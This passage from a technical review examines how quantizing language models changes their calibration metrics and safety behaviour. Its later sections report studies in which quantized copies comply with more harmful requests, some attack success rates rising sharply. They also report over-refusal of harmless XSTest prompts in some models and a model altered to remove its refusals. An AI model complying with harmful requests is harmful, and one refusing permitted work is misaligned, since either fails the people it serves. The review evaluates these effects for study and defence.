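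Temperature scaling also does not correct a shift towards one label. In the yes-or-no example, the temperature that minimises ECE (about 2.3, with the two groups in separate bins) reduces it from 0.28 to 0.17, but the copy still answers "no" to every question. Correcting the shift requires adding a constant to the "yes" score.

A corrected copy can therefore have a lower ECE than the original and still give different answers. Yang and colleagues fitted the best temperature for each model and dataset. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the average ECE of the GPTQ copies made with Wikipedia text was 0.015 above the original models' before the correction and 0.048 below it afterwards. The correction did not change any answers. Across all the quantized copies in the study, average agreement with the original on these benchmarks was 82% both before and after it.

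More flexible corrections can change a model's answers without restoring the original ones. Vector scaling, which adjusts each option's score separately, raised average accuracy from 68.3% to 70.3% but lowered agreement with the original model from 82% to 78%. Researchers fit such corrections to the correct answers, not to the original model's answers, which were often wrong.

### Choosing doubtful examples as quantization data

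Temperature scaling, like the trained prompts of Zhong and colleagues, acts on a finished copy. Yang and colleagues propose acting earlier, with a method they call Doubt-Preserving Quantization (DPQ). It leaves GPTQ unchanged and replaces some of its usual sample texts with questions on which the original model was unsure:

1. Collect a pool of candidates. Theirs had 512 school science questions and 512 questions from SQuAD2, where the model must decide whether a passage contains the answer.
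2. Run the original model on each candidate and compute its doubt, 1 − (p₁ − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest option probabilities. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 give a doubt of 0.98, while 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.10.
3. Fill a chosen share of the quantization data with the most doubtful candidates and the rest with ordinary text or random questions.
4. Run GPTQ on the mixture.

The idea follows from the margin result, since answers to low-margin questions flip most easily. Including these questions makes errors on the activations behind those answers count for more in GPTQ's objective. Difficult questions do not necessarily have low margins. If a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.99, the margin is large and the answer is unlikely to flip.

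Yang and colleagues tested DPQ at 4 bits on eight models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. On SQuAD2, copies made with Wikipedia text agreed with the original on 74% of questions. Agreement rose to 85% with 128 samples, three-quarters of them doubtful. It was 81% with only doubtful samples, so the ordinary samples also helped.

The three-quarters recipe's advantage over other question-based mixtures is less certain. Agreement was between 81% and 82% when the doubtful share of the data was zero, a quarter, a half or all, and random questions alone gave 83%, so the isolated peak at three-quarters could partly be luck. Without Llama-3.2-1B, which Yang and colleagues treat as a stress case, the three-quarters recipe still had the highest agreement, at 94%, but led the next recipe by only 0.3 points.

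On the six multiple-choice benchmarks, the same recipe did worse than most of the alternatives. Its agreement with the original was 82%, compared with 84% for random questions in the format of the task and 86%, the highest, for NF4, which uses no quantization data. Yang and colleagues conclude that the best recipe depends on which behaviour the copy needs to preserve, with a large share of doubtful examples for deciding whether a question has an answer and a milder mixture for general multiple-choice questions.

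The choice also depends on whether the quantized model should match the original or be well calibrated. In a repeat of the SQuAD2 test with AWQ in place of GPTQ, a half-doubtful mixture gave 86% agreement with the original, compared with 85% for Wikipedia text, but Wikipedia text gave the lower ECE, 0.21 compared with 0.25.

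## Measured changes in calibration after quantization

In published tests, quantizing a language model to 4 bits has usually changed its ECE by a few percentage points or less, in either direction. Much larger increases appear in some very small models and at precisions below 4 bits. Some researchers conclude from these results that quantization consistently damages calibration, while others call the effect minor.

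### Early results with 4-bit GPTQ

Proskurina and colleagues published one of the first studies of calibration after quantization in 2024. They used GPTQ to round the weights of 13 models to 4 bits. The models were Mistral-7B, LLaMA-7B, and two older families of open models, BLOOM (five sizes) and OPT (six sizes). Each model answered six multiple-choice tests of school science and everyday reasoning. The researchers calculated ECE for tests with two options and ACE for the others.

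Quantization changed calibration error by up to about 4 points. LLaMA-7B had one of the largest rises, from 37.8% to 41.9% on HellaSwag. But on BoolQ, error fell by 3.5 points from 30.1% for the smallest OPT model and by 2.9 points from 26.9% for the smallest BLOOM model. Proskurina and colleagues describe the general trend as an increase.

The starting values were very high, between 34% and 65% on HellaSwag. The four models with about 7 billion weights had an average confidence of 96% to 97% on this test, and about 95% even when they were wrong. Each option's score was the product of its token probabilities, a rule that tends to produce extreme confidences. When a model is overconfident at almost every level, its ECE is close to average confidence minus accuracy, so

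change in ECE ≈ change in average confidence − change in accuracy

Before quantization, LLaMA-7B had an average confidence of 96.8% and an accuracy of 56.9%. The gap of 39.9 points is close to its reported calibration error of 37.8%. GPTQ raised the calibration error by 4 points but lowered average confidence by 0.3 points, so the rise probably came from lost accuracy.

The same applies to another of the study's main findings, that quantization lowers confidence in the true answer. This is the average probability a model gives to the correct option, whether or not it chooses that option. It fell by a statistically significant amount in all four models, by between 0.6 points (OPT) and 3.1 points (LLaMA). But if a model puts 96% of its probability on one option, the probability it gives to the correct option is close to 100% when it is right and close to 0% when it is wrong, so the average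 is nearly the same as accuracy. Before quantization, the two figures were 56.8% and 56.9% for LLaMA, and 61.1% and 61.3% for Mistral.

### How often ECE gets worse

Yang and colleagues tested eight models on nine sets of questions, which gives 72 combinations. For each metric, the table shows the share of combinations in which the 4-bit copy did worse than the original.

| 4-bit method | Accuracy worse | ECE worse | Brier score worse |
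|---|---|---|---|
| NF4 | 85% | 67% | 82% |
| GPTQ with random questions | 83% | 61% | 86% |
| GPTQ with C4 text | 83% | 65% | 78% |
| GPTQ with Wikipedia text | 76% | 58% | 83% |

If rounding had no effect on ECE, about 36 of the 72 pairs would get worse by chance, give or take about four. At the lowest figure, 58%, ECE got worse in 42 pairs, which could easily happen by chance. At the highest, 67%, it got worse in 48 pairs, which is some evidence of a real loss. The pairs share models and questions, so their results tend to move together, which weakens this evidence. Accuracy got worse in up to 61 of the 72 pairs, which is much clearer evidence of a loss.

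The average changes in ECE were also small. They ranged from −0.009 to +0.015 for NF4, two of the GPTQ versions and one of the DPQ mixtures, depending on the method and the group of tests. Each test had 299 to 1,000 questions, so a change of this size in a single pair would be hard to distinguish from chance.

ECE got worse less often than accuracy because confidence often fell as well. Yang and colleagues report average confidence separately for right and wrong answers. On the six multiple-choice benchmarks where every question has an answer, the averages were:

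| Version | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Change in ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.723 | 0.842 | 0.707 | |
| NF4 | 0.695 | 0.835 | 0.710 | +0.015 |
| GPTQ with random questions | 0.688 | 0.806 | 0.682 | +0.002 |

Combining these averages gives an overall confidence of roughly 0.80 for the originals, 0.80 for NF4 and 0.77 for GPTQ. NF4 lowered accuracy by about 3 points but confidence by less than 1 point, so the models became more overconfident. GPTQ lowered accuracy slightly more than NF4 did, but confidence fell by almost the same amount as accuracy and ECE hardly changed, so ECE alone would not reveal the lost accuracy.

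In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) loaded five models (Phi-2, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and two sizes of Qwen2.5) in NF4 and in LLM.int8(). On a test of recognising toxic comments, NF4 lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy by 14% and its average confidence by 13%. If both figures are percentage points, the gap between accuracy and confidence changed by only one point, although the model became much worse at the task.

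Singh and Sajjad measured adaptive calibration error (ACE) on five question sets, including 10,000 questions from BoolQ. NF4 raised the error of Llama-2-7B on some sets and lowered it on others. The two Qwen models had the same or higher error after quantization, while Mistral-7B tended to improve. Phi-2's error was fairly stable under NF4 but erratic under LLM.int8(), which also reduced its accuracy on film reviews by 17%. Singh and Sajjad conclude that quantization generally has a minor effect on calibration and often improves it.

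### Small models, with confidence intervals

Abbas and colleagues tested which changes in ECE were larger than chance would explain. They ran eight small models on five question sets in both NF4 and LLM.int8(), which gave 80 comparisons with the 16-bit originals. They calculated ECE with ten equal-width bins and a paired bootstrap interval for each change.

The interval excluded zero in 11 of the 80 comparisons, and about 4 would do so by chance. Six of the 11 were improvements. Eight of the 11 came from NF4, which had 40 comparisons and so about 2 expected by chance. NF4 therefore does seem to change ECE in some small models, but it improved it as often as it worsened it:

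| Model | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in ECE | Change in ECE after removing the label shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | BoolQ | −10.7 | +0.154 | −0.031 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | BoolQ | −6.1 | +0.037 | −0.008 |
| Gemma-3-1B | HellaSwag | −1.8 | +0.023 | |
| SmolLM2-360M | ARC-Easy | −1.9 | +0.019 | |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | PIQA | −1.6 | −0.012 | −0.017 |
| Gemma-3-1B | BoolQ | −5.7 | −0.020 | −0.011 |
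| TinyLlama-1.1B | BoolQ | +2.3 | −0.022 | −0.002 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | BoolQ | −1.5 | −0.071 | −0.055 |

The last column corrects for a shift towards one label, such as SmolLM2-135M's shift towards "no" on BoolQ. It applies only to tests with two options. Across both quantizers, the correction removed more than half of the change in four of the six BoolQ cases, including both losses. In three of the four NF4 improvements, accuracy fell while ECE improved.

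A small test can miss a large effect, so an interval that includes zero does not prove that nothing changed. Abbas and colleagues therefore also ran equivalence tests to check whether the whole 90% interval for a change lies within a chosen margin. They could rule out changes larger than 0.02 in 48 of the 80 comparisons and changes larger than 0.03 in 68. In the other 12, the change was larger than 0.03 or they could not rule out one that large.

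They chose these margins partly by running the whole evaluation twice. Across 120 combinations of model, precision and test, ECE differed between the two runs by 0.0035 on average. Both runs used the same questions, so this figure excludes the larger variation that a new sample of questions would bring. A reported change of 0.002 or 0.003 could therefore come from rerunning the evaluation alone.

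### UBCE can reward overconfidence

Zhong and colleagues make the strongest claim of damage, concluding that quantized models are consistently worse calibrated. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Qwen-2.5-7B with two 4-bit quantizers, GPTQ and the one in bitsandbytes, on ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. They took confidence both from a yes-or-no probability and from a number stated in the model's output, and scored each with two metrics. Error was higher after quantization in 41 of the 48 resulting comparisons.

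The 48 results come from only six quantized models, each scored eight times, so they are not independent tests. Of the 41 increases, 15 were under 2%, and every change for Mistral was within 3% in either direction.

One of the two metrics is the Brier score. The other is Zhong and colleagues' own, the upper bound calibration error (UBCE):

UBCE = P(wrong) × average confidence when wrong + P(right) × (1 − average confidence when right)

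UBCE is the average absolute difference between confidence and correctness, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It compares each confidence with a single outcome, whereas ECE compares the average confidence in a bin with the share of right answers. A perfectly calibrated model with confidence 0.7 on every answer therefore has a UBCE of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, not zero.

Suppose the model is right 70% of the time and its confidence rises while its answers stay the same:

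| Confidence on every answer | ECE | Brier score | UBCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

ECE and the Brier score get worse as the model becomes overconfident, but UBCE improves. If a model is right more than half the time, raising its confidence in every answer lowers UBCE, and the best score comes from 100% confidence in every answer.

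Zhong and colleagues prove that UBCE is never lower than ECE or the Brier score, and the values in the table are consistent with this. But UBCE can rise even when calibration error falls. Correcting the confidence from 1.0 to 0.7 removes all of the calibration error but raises UBCE from 0.30 to 0.42.

UBCE also depends on accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model with confidence 0.9 scores 0.18, less than half the score of one with confidence 0.7. Comparing each original model with its quantized copy avoids this problem because every model rated the same answers, so the share of correct answers was identical. Differences in UBCE still reflect both calibration and sharpness, meaning how close the confidences are to 0 or 1. If quantization made a model less certain, UBCE could rise even if the added uncertainty was justified.

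The Brier results are better evidence. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, and on a fixed pool of answers it rises only if calibration gets worse or confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well. It rose in 21 of 24 measurements, and all three exceptions were Mistral under GPTQ. Quantization therefore usually made these models' judgements of the answers less useful, but the Brier score does not show how much of that loss came from worse calibration.

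### Trained prompts as a repair

Zhong and colleagues also tried to repair the quantized models by placing 256 trainable vectors, called a soft prompt, in front of each question. They left the models' own weights unchanged and trained the vectors on up to 4,000 examples each from ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, with answers marked right or wrong. Afterwards, 38 of the 48 error measurements were lower.

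The ten exceptions include all four UBCE measurements of Qwen's yes-or-no probability, where UBCE rose by 40% to 53%. Under GPTQ, however, the Brier score for the same confidences fell by 10% on ARC-Challenge and 15% on CommonsenseQA. The two metrics can move in opposite directions when training lowers a model's confidence.

The prompts did more than undo the effect of quantization. For Mistral, quantization had changed the Brier score by less than 3%, but the trained prompts cut it by 26% to 44%, so most of the error they removed must already have been in the original model. Zhong and colleagues trained prompts only for the quantized copies, so their results do not show whether an original model with its own trained prompt would still be better calibrated than its copy.

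Trained prompts can also change the answers. With a trained prompt, the bitsandbytes copy of Mistral rose from 55.5% to 71.7% accuracy on CommonsenseQA, while the GPTQ copy fell slightly. A Llama copy lost about 2 points on MMLU, which was not in the training data. A team that adds such a prompt has changed the model again and needs to repeat its other tests.

The comparison with temperature scaling is less informative. On ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling gave the Mistral copies Brier scores of 0.249 to 0.251 and UBCE of 0.499. A model with confidence 0.5 on every answer would have a Brier score of 0.25 and UBCE of 0.5, so temperature scaling apparently moved almost all confidences close to 0.5. Yet the trained prompts had a lower Brier score than temperature scaling in only three of the four comparisons.

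### Discrimination after quantization

Quantization slightly weakened discrimination in the averages from Yang and colleagues, regardless of how ECE changed. The gap between confidence on right and wrong answers shrank from 0.135 in the originals to 0.125 in both the NF4 copies and the GPTQ copies made with random questions.

Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, looked at discrimination by subject. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered the same 3,000 trivia questions in 16 bits and in Q5_K_M, a GGUF level with nearly 6 bits per weight. Confidence was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Cacioli calculated AUROC for each of four subjects, along with a normalised measure called the M-ratio:

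M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

Here d′ measures how well the model performs the task. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed link between confidence and correctness. A meta-d′/d′ ratio of 1 means that confidence carries as much information about correctness as the model's performance allows.

| Subject | AUROC, 16-bit | AUROC, Q5_K_M | M-ratio, 16-bit | M-ratio, Q5_K_M |
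|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.680 | 0.710 | 1.54 | 0.61 |
| History | 0.672 | 0.669 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Geography | 0.668 | 0.629 | 0.80 | 1.21 |
| Science | 0.643 | 0.619 | 1.44 | 1.35 |

The AUROC ranking of the subjects is the same at both precisions, but the M-ratio ranking changes, with arts going from first in 16 bits to last in Q5_K_M. Cacioli attributes this to the division by d′, which changed by different amounts in different subjects. For arts, d′ was 0.56 in 16 bits and 0.89 in Q5_K_M, and a ratio with such a small denominator is unstable.

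Four subjects are very few for comparing rankings. Two random orders of four items match one time in 24, and at 16-bit precision history leads geography by only 0.004. The M-ratio may also vary this much even when precision stays the same. Science had the lowest ratio of the four subjects (0.79) on an earlier set of questions and the highest on the new set, both in Q5_K_M.

Cacioli found the problem after a failed experiment. The earlier result had suggested that the model judged its own science answers poorly, so Cacioli trained it on science questions. The software could only test the trained model in 16 bits, and none of the four planned tests succeeded. In 16 bits, science already had one of the two highest ratios, so the training had targeted a weakness the 16-bit model did not have.

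### Larger models and fewer bits

Most of these results come from models with 8 billion weights or fewer. Zhong and colleagues also tested six sizes of Qwen-2.5 on ARC-Challenge, using the models' stated confidence. They conclude that the problem exists at every size, but at 14 and 32 billion weights the changes in UBCE after quantization were close to zero, ranging from −0.003 to +0.021.

At 7 billion weights, UBCE rose by 24% under GPTQ and 26% under bitsandbytes. The main results show changes of −1.6% and +0.2% for what appears to be the same comparison, perhaps because the models were rating a different pool of answers. If the pool can change the result that much, the figures for the larger models are uncertain too.

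Other evidence also suggests that larger models change less when quantized. Proskurina and colleagues measured the distance between each original model's probabilities and those of its quantized copy. This distance was generally smaller for larger models, with LLaMA-7B as an exception. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that quantizing Qwen3 models with AWQ or to FP8, an 8-bit format, made ECE and AUROC slightly worse, with larger effects in the smaller models.

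Quantizing below 4 bits can severely damage calibration. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) tests plain rounding on a model with 0.6 billion weights that answers multiple-choice questions by letter. It also averages the model's probabilities over four orders of the options to cancel any preference for a position.

| Bits | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | ECE, four orders averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
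| 16 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.182 | 0.032 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.183 | 0.020 |
| 6 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.167 | 0.033 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.332 | 0.087 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.514 | 0.054 |

Accuracy falls by 14 points between 16 and 4 bits while confidence stays the same, so almost all of the rise in ECE comes from lost accuracy. At 3 bits, accuracy is at chance level, and confidence is higher than at 16 or 4 bits.

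Averaging over the option orders makes the 3-bit model look well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.054. Its average confidence drops to 0.31, close to its accuracy of 0.26, which is about chance. Its AUROC is about 0.5. With this averaging, its ECE is lower than that of the 4-bit model, which answers 48% of the questions correctly. A release threshold based on ECE could therefore reject the 4-bit model and accept the 3-bit one.

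Plain rounding of such a small model is close to a worst case. For a model with 1.7 billion weights, ECE rose only from 0.240 to 0.284 after quantization to 4 bits.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models | Quantizers | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proskurina and colleagues | 13, up to 13B | GPTQ | Product of token probabilities | ECE or ACE changed by up to about 4 points, both ways |
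| Singh and Sajjad | 5, about 3B to 7B | NF4, LLM.int8() | Probability of a one-token answer | ACE changes minor and mixed |
| Zhong and colleagues | 3, 7B to 8B | GPTQ, bitsandbytes 4-bit | Yes-or-no probability, stated number | Brier score or UBCE higher in 41 of 48 |
| Yang and colleagues | 8, 0.5B to 8B | GPTQ, NF4 | Averaged option scores | ECE higher in 58% to 67% of pairs |
| Abbas and colleagues | 8, under 2B | NF4, LLM.int8() | Averaged option scores | 5 losses and 6 improvements in 80 |

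The choice of metric explains much of the difference. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the same quantized copies had a worse Brier score in 78% to 86% of pairs but a worse ECE in only 58% to 67%. The Brier score also rises when a model loses accuracy or discrimination, and quantization usually reduces both somewhat. Zhong and colleagues used the Brier score and UBCE, so a higher rate of damage is unsurprising.

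Whether ECE rises or falls after quantization depends partly on how confidence is scored. When confidence was the product of token probabilities, the older models were so overconfident that any loss of accuracy added almost directly to ECE. Averaged scores are usually less extreme and closer to accuracy, so the same loss can raise or lower ECE.

The effect of quantization also depends on the model's calibration beforehand. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) tests models that match images with text. Quantization often improved calibration in models that began underconfident after training on curated data, but it worsened calibration in models that began overconfident after training on noisier web data. The paper attributes the improvement to a regularising effect of the rounding noise. A simpler explanation could be that quantization lowers accuracy without changing confidence, which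 would narrow the gap between the two in underconfident models and widen it in overconfident ones.

Quantizers also differ in how much they change ECE, even at the same number of bits. Yang and colleagues found that GPTQ raised ECE by an average of 0.015 with Wikipedia text as its quantization data and 0.002 with random questions. That difference of 0.013 is as large as many of the effects under dispute.

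Sample size limits the precision of all these comparisons. Yang and colleagues had only 299 questions for ARC-Challenge. In the study by Abbas and colleagues, the interval for the change in SmolLM2-360M on ARC-Easy ran from +0.001 to +0.037, so the change could be anything from negligible to as large as most of those in the literature. Counting how many changes are positive, without considering intervals, gives such a result the same weight as a precise one.

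### What ECE adds to accuracy

If a quantized model is overconfident almost everywhere and its accuracy is already known, its ECE adds only how far average confidence has moved. Reporting average confidence directly is clearer because it separates a copy that lost 3 points of accuracy at the same confidence from one that kept its accuracy and became 3 points more confident. ECE rises by about 0.03 in both cases.

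ECE is also a poor substitute for accuracy. Gemma-3-1B lost 5.7 points of accuracy on BoolQ while its ECE improved by 0.020. Discrimination needs to be measured separately too, since *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* found that models with low ECE did not necessarily have high AUROC.

Changes in confidence matter most when a product's behavior depends on them. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tests a system that answers only when its uncertainty is below a threshold, chosen to keep the error rate under 10%. On ARC-Challenge, quantization modestly lowered the accuracy of three models, but all three error rates stayed below the limit. The share of questions answered was more sensitive to quantization, especially for the Gemma model. The 4-bit version's uncertainty exceeded the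 threshold on more questions, so it left more of them unanswered.

An accuracy test alone would not have shown that the system was answering fewer questions. ECE might not have either, because lower confidence improves the ECE of an overconfident model. The team can check directly by running the quantized copy with the product's own threshold and counting how many questions it answers and how many of those it gets right. If either number has changed too much, the team needs to set a new threshold using the quantized copy's confidences.

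## What quantization does to refusals and other safety behaviour

A quantized copy of a model can keep its accuracy and still refuse fewer harmful requests. Published estimates of the drop in refusal rate range from almost nothing to more than 80 percentage points. We need to know how large and common this drop is, and how much of it comes from how researchers count refusals, before asking whether ECE can warn of it.

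### Large losses in AWQ and GPTQ copies

Kadadekar reports the largest losses, having compared 45 quantized copies of six models with their baselines (51 rows in all, counting the baselines). The models are Llama-3.2 (1B and 3B), Qwen2.5 (1.5B and 7B), Phi-2 and Mistral-7B. The copies cover GGUF levels from Q8_0 down to Q2_K, plus 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ. The baseline is the 16-bit original where one was available and otherwise the copy with the highest precision.

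Nine copies are classed as "hidden-danger" rows because refusal fell by at least 10 points while text quality stayed within the 2-point limit. A tenth copy, Mistral-7B at Q2_K, missed the quality limit by 0.12 points. Quality is measured by BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a model's text with that of a reference answer.

| Model | Quantizer | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusal (points) |
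|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral-7B (near case) | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

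Only 11 of the 45 copies used AWQ or GPTQ, but they account for seven of the nine hidden-danger rows. Two more of those 11, both copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, lost quality as well as refusals, so a quality check would have caught them. None of the 22 copies between Q8_0 and Q4_K_M produced a hidden-danger row, and their refusal rates, as scored by Kadadekar's model judge, each moved by less than 3 points.

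The two worst rows are doubtful examples of a hidden loss. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 125 v3*, which covers the same evaluations, attributes the apparent quality gains of the Llama-3.2-1B copies to degenerate, repetitive output that anyone reading a few responses would probably notice. The AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B are better examples, because their quality scores hardly changed.

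The measured loss also depends on how refusals are counted. Kadadekar used both a search for refusal phrases and a model judge, Gemma 3 12B, and the losses in the table appear to come from the phrase search. In the table, Llama-3.2-1B lost 13.6 points at Q3_K_S, but by the judge's count no model's refusal rate changed by more than 8.2 points at that level, so Llama-3.2-1B would not reach the 10-point threshold. For Mistral-7B at Q4_K_M, the two methods gave refusal rates 65 points apart.

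As a check on the judge, Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 responses and agreed with it on 89.9%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.87, where 1 is perfect. Agreement was 91% on plainly harmful requests, 86% on jailbreaks and 74% on TruthfulQA. Kadadekar reports that the relabelling did not change the category of any of the ten copies. But both judges are language models and may make the same mistakes, and no person labelled the responses. In Chimeraforge's *Conclusive Report 134-137*, from the same project, safety classifiers and model judges had a kappa of only 0.15 overall and 0.01 on AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests.

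Chance is a less likely explanation for the losses. The percentages are all multiples of 1/220, so each copy was probably tested on 220 prompts. With that many prompts, a 12-point loss would have a standard error of about 3 points even if a fifth of the labels had changed.

### Correcting the count with human labels

Abbas and colleagues found a much smaller average effect in their eight small models. They collected responses to the 520 requests in AdvBench at 16 bits, under LLM.int8() and under NF4, 12,480 responses in total. They then estimated the true rates in three steps:

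1. A keyword detector and Llama Guard label every response, which sorts the responses into four groups (refusal or not, safe or unsafe).
2. Human labels on 90 of the responses show what share of each group is really refusal and what share is harmful compliance.
3. Multiplying these shares by the size of each group gives corrected rates for each precision.

| | 16-bit | NF4 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
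| Refusals, keyword detector | 58.0% | 53.3% | −4.7 |
| Refusals, human-corrected | 63.6% | 60.0% | −3.6 |
| Harmful compliance, human-corrected | 28.0% | 30.6% | +2.6 |

The keyword detector recorded a 4.7-point drop in refusals. About 2.6 points of that drop were harmful compliance, and another 1.0 were responses that neither refused nor helped, such as rambling text. The remaining 1.1 points were still refusals, in wording that the detector missed. Treating the whole drop as a rise in harmful compliance would overstate that rise by about 80%.

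This was already an improved detector, which checked the whole response and matched both straight and curly apostrophes. It caught 80% of the refusals in the labelled sample. The original keyword list caught 33%, but the sample was deliberately chosen to include many responses of the kinds that list was known to miss.

The 95% interval for the rise in harmful compliance is 1.7 to 3.5 points, but this interval is valid only if the share of responses that humans judge harmful within each group is the same at both precisions. If that share were 2.6 points lower in each group under NF4, the rise would disappear. The labelled sample is too small to rule this out, since the difference could be anywhere between −23 and +31 points. The two annotators also often disagreed before settling on final labels, with a kappa of 0.38.

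The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. According to WildGuard, a separate classifier, refusals fell 4.2 points under NF4, and the direction of change matched the improved detector's in all eight models. Under LLM.int8(), every method showed slightly more refusals than at 16 bits. The averages combine models that barely changed with one whose refusals fell 18.5 points by the keyword count.

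### Harmless requests, falsehoods and stereotypes

Abbas and colleagues also measured over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests, using the 250 safe prompts in XSTest. The average refusal rate across the eight models rose only from 18.6% at 16 bits to 19.1% under NF4. But the rate rose by 22.4 percentage points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 5.2 in Llama-3.2-1B, and fell by 15.2 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7.2 in SmolLM2-360M. All four changes were statistically significant. The responses were labelled by WildGuard, and the researchers could check only eight of its labels against human labels.

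Other safety behaviour changed less. With cloze scoring, NF4 made no significant difference to any model's accuracy on TruthfulQA. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, where the right answer is "unknown", accuracy rose by 2.6 points in one model, fell by 0.8 in another, and did not change significantly in the other six.

### The safest quantizer depends on the model

*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii et al., 2025) compared four quantizers on two models. AWQ and QUIK round weights individually, but QUIK leaves some important ones unrounded. QuIP# and AQLM round weights in groups, replacing each group with the closest entry from a stored list. The models answered 1,067 provocative questions, and Gemma 2 27B judged whether each reply was safe. Before quantization, Llama-3.1-8B gave safe replies to 93.1% of the questions and Mistral-7B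 to 84.8%. The table shows the change in percentage points for each quantized copy.

| Copy | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| AWQ, 4-bit | −3.6 | −1.7 |
| QUIK, 4-bit | +0.2 | −8.4 |
| QuIP#, 4-bit | −8.6 | −5.3 |
| AQLM, 2-bit | −4.0 | −6.9 |
| QuIP#, 2-bit | −8.8 | −14.7 |

QUIK was the safest of the 4-bit methods for Llama and the least safe for Mistral, so a team can't assume that a quantizer that preserved safety in one model will preserve it in another. Using fewer bits did not always reduce safety more, since 2-bit AQLM preserved it better than 4-bit QuIP# on Llama.

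Five linguists also labelled replies from four versions of Llama, with a separate category for gibberish and repeated text. In their labels, the share of safe replies fell by 11.8 points under 2-bit QuIP#, while unsafe replies rose by 6.1 points and gibberish by 5.6. The model judge's labels matched the linguists' 92% of the time but showed a drop in safe replies of only 8.8 points.

The same researchers tried SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety. The original Llama and a version altered to remove its tendency to refuse both scored 73.9%, although only 63% of the altered version's replies in open conversation were safe. A model can therefore lose most of its caution without its multiple-choice score changing. This matters for ECE because researchers usually measure it on multiple-choice questions too.

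### When quantization includes training

Some quantizers also train the model, and training alone can weaken refusals. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three of these quantizers (AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA) alongside AWQ, which involves no training. It reports the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model complies with. This was 0.3% for the original Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table shows the rates for its quantized copies, with ordinary conversations as the quantization data.

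| Method | 8-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ | 10.5% | 17.4% | 38.6% |
| LLM-QAT | 15.1% | 16.9% | 36.9% |
| AQLM | 17.1% | 18.5% | 40.1% |
| QLoRA | 41.7% | 42.3% | 82.0% |

For the three methods that involve training, most of the rise appears at 8 bits, and going from 8 to 4 bits adds less than 2 points. Abbas and colleagues found no loss from 8-bit rounding on its own, so much of the rise probably comes from the training. Training can't explain the 10.5% rate for 8-bit AWQ, which involves no training. That rate may reflect differences in the test settings. When the quantization data contained harmful examples, the 4-bit rates for the three trained methods rose to between 71% and 85%.

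Chen and colleagues also report that the 4-bit AWQ model complied with 42.4% of requests, compared with 0.3% for the original. But the 42.4% comes from a harder test that changes how the model samples its words. Under the same sampling, the original already complied with 25.1% of requests, so the increase is 17 points rather than 42. For Gemma-7B, the matching figures are 10.4% and 17.9%.

The repair method, Q-resafe, identifies the weights that matter most for safety. In the comparison with AWQ, it kept those weights at 16 bits and rounded the rest to 4, which brought Llama's rate back to 25.0%. By default, it treats 60% of the weights as safety-critical. If that default applied here, the repaired copy would average about 11 bits per weight and lose most of the memory saving.

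### Little change in most models, more from temperature

Prasad and Pal (2026) report in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* that ordinary quantization usually neither improves nor harms safety. They tested nine chat models from six families at 16 bits, in 8-bit GPTQ and in 4-bit AWQ, and varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each word. Six judge models labelled about 322,000 responses.

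AWQ left the attack success rate unchanged or lower in seven of the nine models. The one clear increase was from 18.5% to 36.0% in SmolLM3-3B, which also had the weakest safety at 16 bits.

Higher temperatures had more effect on individual decisions. In vulnerable models, up to 53% of decisions flipped at a temperature of 1.0, even where the average attack success rate changed little. Quantization and temperature did not systematically worsen each other's effects.

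Unquantized models are unstable in the same way. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured a flip rate of 5.1% at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. If a comparison uses one response per prompt, some of the changes between the original model and its quantized copy would therefore have happened without quantization.

### Rounding compared with random errors of the same size

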